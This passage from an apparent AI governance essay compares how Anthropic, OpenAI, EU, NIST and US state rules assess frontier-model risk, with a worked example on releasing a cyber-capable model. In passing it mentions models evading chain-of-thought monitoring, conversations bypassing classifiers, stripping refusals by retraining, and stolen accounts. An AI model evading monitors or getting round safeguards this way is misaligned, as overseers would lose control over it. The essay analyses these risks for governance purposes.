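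The October review came out more than two months after the report, so it could influence only later decisions. It also took place outside the formal procedure, because the trust had not asked for a review when the report appeared. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews. Embedded evaluators could have noticed that contractors' conversations bypassed the classifiers, but whether anyone acted on it would still have depended on Anthropic.

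### The European code and OpenAI's framework

European law comes closer to making findings about people and institutions count. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but a developer can follow its Safety and Security chapter to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to:

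1. Consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
2. Write scenarios that describe how each risk could lead to harm.
3. Gather evidence that does not come from testing the model, such as research, incident records and expert opinion.
4. Evaluate the model, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
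5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and go ahead only if it is.
6. Monitor the model after release, for instance through user reports, public forums and outside researchers with free access, and report serious incidents.

The third and fourth steps extend well into the systemic layer. The Code's list of risk sources includes the balance between attackers and defenders, and the number, ability and motives of people who might misuse the model. A signatory whose model could be used to hack hospitals should therefore consider how many criminals would try and how well hospitals could resist them.

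The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not seem to have ordered a withdrawal yet.

The fifth step is the weak point because developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Under the Code, they define risk tiers mainly by what the model can do, and they may add risk estimates. A developer could describe hospitals and criminals at length in its scenarios and then decide whether the risk is acceptable from the model's capability tier alone.

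OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how the Code and California's law affect company policy. Its threshold for harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It covers any model that would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet this threshold, but would fall short of the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

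OpenAI also sets three tiers for loss of control, which has no threshold of its own in the Preparedness Framework. At the top tier, people could no longer rely on monitoring a model, or its chain of thought, to detect whether it was evading their control. Most of these tiers are exploratory. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptably high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added enough protection.

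Findings from real use can reopen an assessment even if the model has not changed. OpenAI must record the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model would no longer hold. For models under the EU Act, it updates its report to regulators if it has reasonable grounds to think the case has been seriously weakened, for example by a serious incident or a new use that materially increases the risk. If police found that a gang was using a released model to shut down hospitals, OpenAI could not rely on unchanged test scores to leave its assessment as it was.

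OpenAI treats harmful manipulation less strictly, setting no tiers for it and relying mostly on monitoring after release. If that monitoring uncovered a campaign that used a thousand accounts to deceive voters, OpenAI could close the accounts, but it has not said what scale of manipulation would make it restrict the model.

### American guidance and state laws

The main US federal guidance is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the standards agency NIST. The latest version seems to be the second draft, from January 2025. It advises developers to identify who might misuse a model, estimate how much the model adds to what they can already do, check that safeguards are adequate before release, and collect evidence of misuse afterwards. This is close to the wider assessment that critics of model testing want. But the guidance is voluntary, so it would not require a developer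 that found a serious problem to act.

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, and Illinois's is the most recent. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and, when they release a new frontier model, describe their risk assessments and any use of outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

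The law holds a company to its own framework but does not let California decide whether a model is safe enough to release. If OpenAI deployed a model whose remaining risk exceeded the level the company calls acceptable, it could be breaking the law. But if a company's framework doesn't mention how quickly hospitals install fixes, no finding about hospitals can put the company in breach.

This gives companies a reason to put less in the documents the law covers. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for being the first company to write a separate and weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy. As thezvi reports, he said the framework contained no binding rules on models that Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic says it separated the two to keep its main policy focused on the gravest risks while meeting legal definitions elsewhere.

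New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's approach and drops that ban, which would have given courts their most direct way to stop a release, including on the basis of evidence about attackers or defences.

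Federal law could replace some of these rules. thezvi describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law. Calvin objected that it would also set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. Anthropic's chief executive has since outlined his own legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development.

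| Instrument | Evidence it calls for beyond model tests | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Safeguards, access, internal monitoring, past failures | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases its board and trust |
| EU Code of Practice | Scenarios, attackers and defenders, use after release | The developer, then the European Commission |
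| OpenAI's legal framework | Outside research, incidents, changes in use | OpenAI, then the European Commission or California's attorney general |
| US misuse guidance | Likely attackers, marginal risk, misuse after release | The developer, if it chooses |
| California's law | Whatever the company's framework includes, plus incidents | The attorney general, for breaches of the law or the company's own framework |
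| New York's law, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | The state, through its new office and the attorney general |

### Defences as another layer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats resilience as another layer of defence, because training, filters and monitoring will each sometimes fail. Its examples include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to unfamiliar threats.

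Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence about how well most of these measures work against harm from AI. A developer can ask a red team to attack its filters, but nobody can start an epidemic to test a country's response. Assessors should therefore give resilience less credit in a safety case than a safeguard that skilled people have repeatedly tried to break.

### One cyber-capable model and two release plans

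Suppose a developer has a model that takes over hardened test networks in nine runs out of ten, and no open-weight model does nearly as well. The developer is deciding whether to give access to 300 vetted organisations that defend software and essential services or to publish the weights.

| Layer and plan | Evidence needed | Who could supply it | Finding that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
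| Capability, vetted defenders | Attacks on a test network with a live security team | An independent or government evaluator | The team usually misses the attack, so users may run the model only in a space the developer monitors |
| Capability, open weights | The same test, after specialists have removed the model's refusals and retrained it for attacks | The developer, with an outside check | The retrained model can do much more than any open model, so the developer keeps the weights private |
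| Human interaction, vetted defenders | Account records, and attempts by hired testers to get through the vetting | The developer and an independent tester | A tester with an invented company gets an account, so the developer stops adding users |
| Human interaction, open weights | Numbers and aims of criminal groups, and how far the model helps people of moderate skill | Police, intelligence agencies and independent researchers | Many groups that lack the skill today could mount serious attacks |
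| Systemic, vetted defenders | The share of exposed organisations that have installed the fixes | Cyber security agencies and software makers | Fixes exist but few organisations install them, so the restricted period lasts longer |
| Systemic, open weights | The same share among the slowest hospitals and utilities, on the day of release | Government | Too many remain exposed, so the developer postpones publication |

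Under the plan for vetted defenders, the human interaction layer matters most. If each of the 300 organisations has 40 users, there are 12,000 accounts. Suppose one account in 5,000 reaches an attacker each year, through theft or a dishonest employee. The chance that at least one account reaches an attacker in a given year is then 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹²⁰⁰⁰, or about 91%. Cutting the programme to 1,000 accounts would lower the chance to about 18% but leave fewer people looking for flaws.

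The developer should therefore expect an account to be stolen and find out how quickly it would notice. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours, so a thief with eight hours of access would often not finish a comparable attack. A thief using a channel with no logs, like Anthropic's contractor platforms, might have months of access. A test in which outsiders deliberately misuse a few accounts would measure the detection time in days, and the developer could use the result to decide how many accounts to issue.

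The plan's benefits also need evidence. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) reports that defenders using Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The systemic layer would need a count of how many users have installed the fixes, which is still missing for Glasswing and Daybreak.

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, capability tests provide most of the evidence needed to judge the risk. The model can finish an attack by itself, so a trial that found little benefit for unskilled users would be less reassuring than in biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work. If specialists can retrain the model into something far more dangerous than any open model, the developer already has a strong reason not to publish, and studies of people would mainly show how urgent the problem is.

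Systemic evidence could still change the date. Suppose defenders get the model first and need 30 days to find and fix a set of serious flaws. If half of the remaining hospitals then install the fixes every 55 days, the pace in the earlier patching example, the share of exposed hospitals would fall to 5% about 268 days after defenders get the model. If half install them every 20 days, it would take about 116 days. A developer with a 5% limit would have to wait about five months longer in the first case, even though the model is the same.

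Even this is too optimistic, since people with the weights would look for flaws that the defenders had missed. A rival could also publish an equivalent model after six months. Further delay would then protect hospitals much less, although the developer would still have avoided making things worse during those six months.

No existing rule would require an assessment of this model to cover all six rows. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber attack, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway. OpenAI's framework would cover the capability rows and part of the human interaction rows. The EU Code would add attackers and defenders to the assessment, but would let the developer decide what number of exposed hospitals is unacceptable.

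### Who should assess a country's defences

An AI company cannot inspect a hospital's servers or count a country's criminal gangs. It would have to guess, and could easily skew its guesses to favour releasing a model. This is a good reason not to make developers measure national defences themselves, but a weaker reason to leave those defences out of risk assessments, because developers can use figures produced by others, much as aircraft designers use weather records.

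Different organisations are best placed to supply different parts of the evidence. Developers know their models, their users and the misuse they detect. For example, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes attackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It judges how much Claude helped them by the speed, scale and depth of their operations. The report covers only attackers Anthropic caught, so readers can't tell from it how many Anthropic missed. Independent evaluators can run attacks against live defenders and try to cheat the vetting. Governments can find out how fast hospitals install fixes and how many groups have the means and motive to attack them.

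Current proposals deal mostly with evidence about developers. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate, and for countries to harmonise their rules. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes regulations for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Amodei wants embedded evaluators across the industry, and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, calls for similar steps. Evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI would learn a lot about the company, but almost nothing about outside systems such as the water supply.

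Governments would have to fill that gap, perhaps by measuring each year, for each essential service, the share of organisations still exposed to a known flaw after 30, 90 and 180 days and the share whose security teams stop a simulated attack. As when setting safeguards, developers would have to use the figures for the least prepared place an attacker could reach. Where no figure existed, they would have to assume the defence did not work. Otherwise, a government's failure to collect data would make it easier to release a dangerous model.

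A public list of badly protected hospitals would help criminals, so agencies might have to publish only totals and show evaluators the details in confidence. Officials may also overstate how prepared their own country is, which is a reason to have outsiders run the simulated attacks.

Sharing the work would also give developers a commercial reason to help improve defences. In the hospital example, a company could release its model five months earlier if hospitals installed fixes every 20 days instead of every 55.
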